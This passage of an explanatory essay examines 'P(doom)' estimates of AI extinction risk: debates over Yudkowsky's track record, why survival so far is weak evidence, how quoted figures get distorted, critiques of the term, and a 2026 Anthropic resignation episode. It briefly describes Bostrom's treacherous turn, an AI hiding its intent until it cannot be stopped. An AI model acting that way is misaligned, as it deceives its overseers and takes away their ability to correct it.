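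Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits him with winning a later bet against Paul Christiano over whether AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result supports his view of how fast AI would improve, but it is not direct evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought Garfinkel was asking the wrong question. He wrote that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, most people with clean records had never claimed anything bold. He thought readers should use Yudkowsky to decide which ideas to take seriously and worry less about his exact percentages. Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years.

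Yudkowsky may not deserve all the credit for those ideas. Another commenter found a December 1998 email in which Nick Bostrom told him that a machine could be highly intelligent without caring about morality. Yudkowsky still believed the opposite then.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said this was separate from whether his estimates were good. He gave the analogy of someone who, in 2020, put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, everyone else would have raised their estimates a little, moving closer to that person's, but this wouldn't show that 50% was right.

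Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that the exact number matters a great deal to donors. If AI has a probability *p* of killing everyone, then preventing an engineered plague can save humanity only in the other 1 − *p* of cases, so the value of that work is multiplied by 1 − *p*. The work keeps half its value if *p* is 50%, but only a ten-thousandth if *p* is 99.99%, a figure that Shah had heard second-hand attributed to Yudkowsky.

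Ngo replied that nobody should take Yudkowsky's numbers literally. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his main claims and other researchers give them 10%. A donor could halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and give it 30% of the weight, which yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. That is about twice the 10% the donor would get by ignoring him, a difference Ngo thought was small compared with a donor's other uncertainties.

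Shah is more persuasive about donors, who need estimates of the risk to divide a budget between AI and disease. Ngo is more persuasive about researchers, who need to know which dangers are real when they choose a topic. A donor who used Garfinkel's own estimate, a "low-to-mid-single-digits" percentage for this century, would move almost no money away from work on disease.

### Why survival settles so little

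Garfinkel could count the nanotechnology prediction against Yudkowsky because its deadline had passed. Most estimates of extinction risk from AI cover periods that end decades from now, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for or against them.

Suppose that in 2011 one person put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 50% and another put it at 5%, and that both spread the risk evenly over the ninety years. By 2026 a sixth of that time had passed. The higher estimate implied about a 92% chance that humanity would survive to 2026 (100% minus a sixth of 50%), and the lower one about 99%. Survival to 2026 was therefore about 1.08 times as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the higher one a 48% chance instead of 50%.

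Waiting longer doesn't help much in judging between the estimates. If people are still alive in 2100, the optimist will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the pessimist 50%, so the optimist's probability will have been only 1.9 times as high.

Few people would spread the risk evenly over time anyway. Legg's range applies only once human-level AI exists, and if nearly all the danger comes after that point, surviving the years before it doesn't test his estimate. Survival is strong evidence only against forecasters who confidently predicted extinction by a particular date. Anyone who had given a 90% chance of everyone dying by 2010, for example, would have given survival a tenth of the probability that someone who saw no danger gave it.

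The journalist Tim Harford discusses the same difficulty in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing experts' predictions, recommends tying a forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now involved in a project that uses AI forecasters to predict a range of disasters caused by AI, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Disasters of that size may happen, so people can check how good the forecasts are. The largest disaster in the range is the death of a tenth of humanity, which the AI forecasters put at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

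This is probably the best available way to test such numbers, but it assumes that small disasters give warning of large ones. In Bostrom's treacherous turn there would be no such warning, because the machine causes no trouble until nobody can stop it.

### How old numbers travel

One widely read online list of P(doom) figures dates Legg's 2011 answer to 2025, so readers would think the Google DeepMind co-founder had seen modern AI when he gave it. The list also omits that his estimate was for the first year after human-level AI, and it reduces Holden Karnofsky's warning against overconfidence to "10–90%".

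Other entries show an estimate without the reasoning behind it. The list gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. In 2023 he said he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that such AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is certain would have to double the 20% figure, but the list explains this only in a footnote.

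The list also includes the 50% that newspapers reported for Paul Christiano in spring 2023, which was for the broadest of the outcomes he considered. That same spring, the headline of Bove (2023), *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, gave his smaller estimate for an AI takeover that leaves most people dead. Neither number was wrong, but a reader who saw both might easily have thought Christiano had changed his mind.

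The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the year of each person's estimate and quotes the sentence it came from. It shows, for example, that Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks's estimate was above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier.

### A dark joke and its critics

The name for these numbers, "P(doom)", seems to have come from Tim Tyler, a programmer, who used it in a LessWrong comment on 25 May 2009. It was a joke that everyone on the site would get, because mathematicians write the probability of an event as P(event). The term stayed on the site and among AI researchers for more than a decade. Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI in public. By July a business magazine was showing readers how to calculate their own P(doom), and in December the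 New York Times called it a grim new metric. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label after the term.

By January 2024, some of the people who had made the term "p(doom)" popular were tired of it. That month, a LessWrong member asked others to stop using it because nobody could tell which outcome, period or conditions a speaker had in mind. Some critics think people give the number mainly to show that they belong to the group that has thought seriously about AI risk. This is consistent with how people in the field ask each other for it at parties and on podcasts, but Altman and Demis Hassabis have both refused to give one without losing their place in the discussion.

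A numerical estimate can also be mistaken for knowledge. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says that most people who hear "10%" from a safety researcher assume it's an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, agrees that a percentage lends authority to what would otherwise sound like a wild claim. Hinton, whose own estimate of 10% to 20% is one of the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is "just giving you their gut feeling".

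Harford worries more about what the number leaves out. He describes a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knows only that the risk is 10% doesn't know whether to guard its power stations, its DNA laboratories or its AI companies.

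Toby Ord defended numerical estimates in 2018, arguing that describing the risk only in words is worse. If everyone stopped giving numbers, Yudkowsky and Garfinkel could both call the risk "serious" and nobody would notice that one of them thinks it at least ten times as likely as the other does.

People can also use numbers to compare ways of reducing the risk. Gowers (2026) reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, that would save over eight million lives on average. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 5% to 4.9% or from 50% to 49.9%, so it is less dependent on anyone's P(doom), though nobody knows how to measure a 0.1% reduction either.

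A rough percentage is useful if it comes with the event it refers to, a date and any conditions. Most of the complaints are about percentages that no longer include these details.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 brought AI extinction risk to the attention of people who had never heard of P(doom). Coxon wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, but he gave no probability. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares vested, forfeiting them. Within hours, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

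News coverage soon conflated the two statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and made the deadline about six years earlier. Shendruk, who was telling readers not to trust the number, made the same change to the date. Putting a 10% risk in a little over four years instead of ten more than doubles the annual risk. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered the current risk low, which most coverage left out. But Maxwell also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the widely quoted sentence.

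Even careful reports slightly changed the meaning of Hubinger's estimate. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* joins two of his phrases. Taken literally, it gives the odds that AI will be able to kill everyone, but he meant the odds that it will do so.

Axios counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's post. Many people thought Hubinger's reply was a terrible blunder by a company about to go public. Others thought Anthropic was using fear as advertising. Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op, according to Duncan, although Musk had been giving similar odds since 2024. The engineer Bryan Cantrill, whom Gold quotes with approval, thought technologists were irresponsible to spread such fear. More than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence,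 invited his colleagues to a briefing.

Hubinger's 10% estimate was not new, so it is odd that it caused so much more alarm than Hinton's or Dario Amodei's. Harford and Axios offer explanations that have little to do with whether 10% is right. Harford suggests that the cause may have been the timing, soon after an AI-powered attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, or the cheerful exclamation mark. Axios adds that Americans were already unhappy with AI over jobs and electricity bills.

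Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist and one of the outsiders Kruel wrote to for his interviews, was among those who decided to look into AI extinction risk properly. He had been putting it off, partly because he feared the obligations he would have to his grandson if he came to believe the worst. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone, much as Pat Hayes had told Kruel that a machine would have no feelings about people. Gowers now calls this a first-layer argument, one that comes to mind at once and that the other side answered long ago.

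In autumn 2026 someone gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner. He finished it within a day and found it better than he had expected from the reviews. He has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, but he says he is far too uncertain about the risk to persuade anyone of a particular view.
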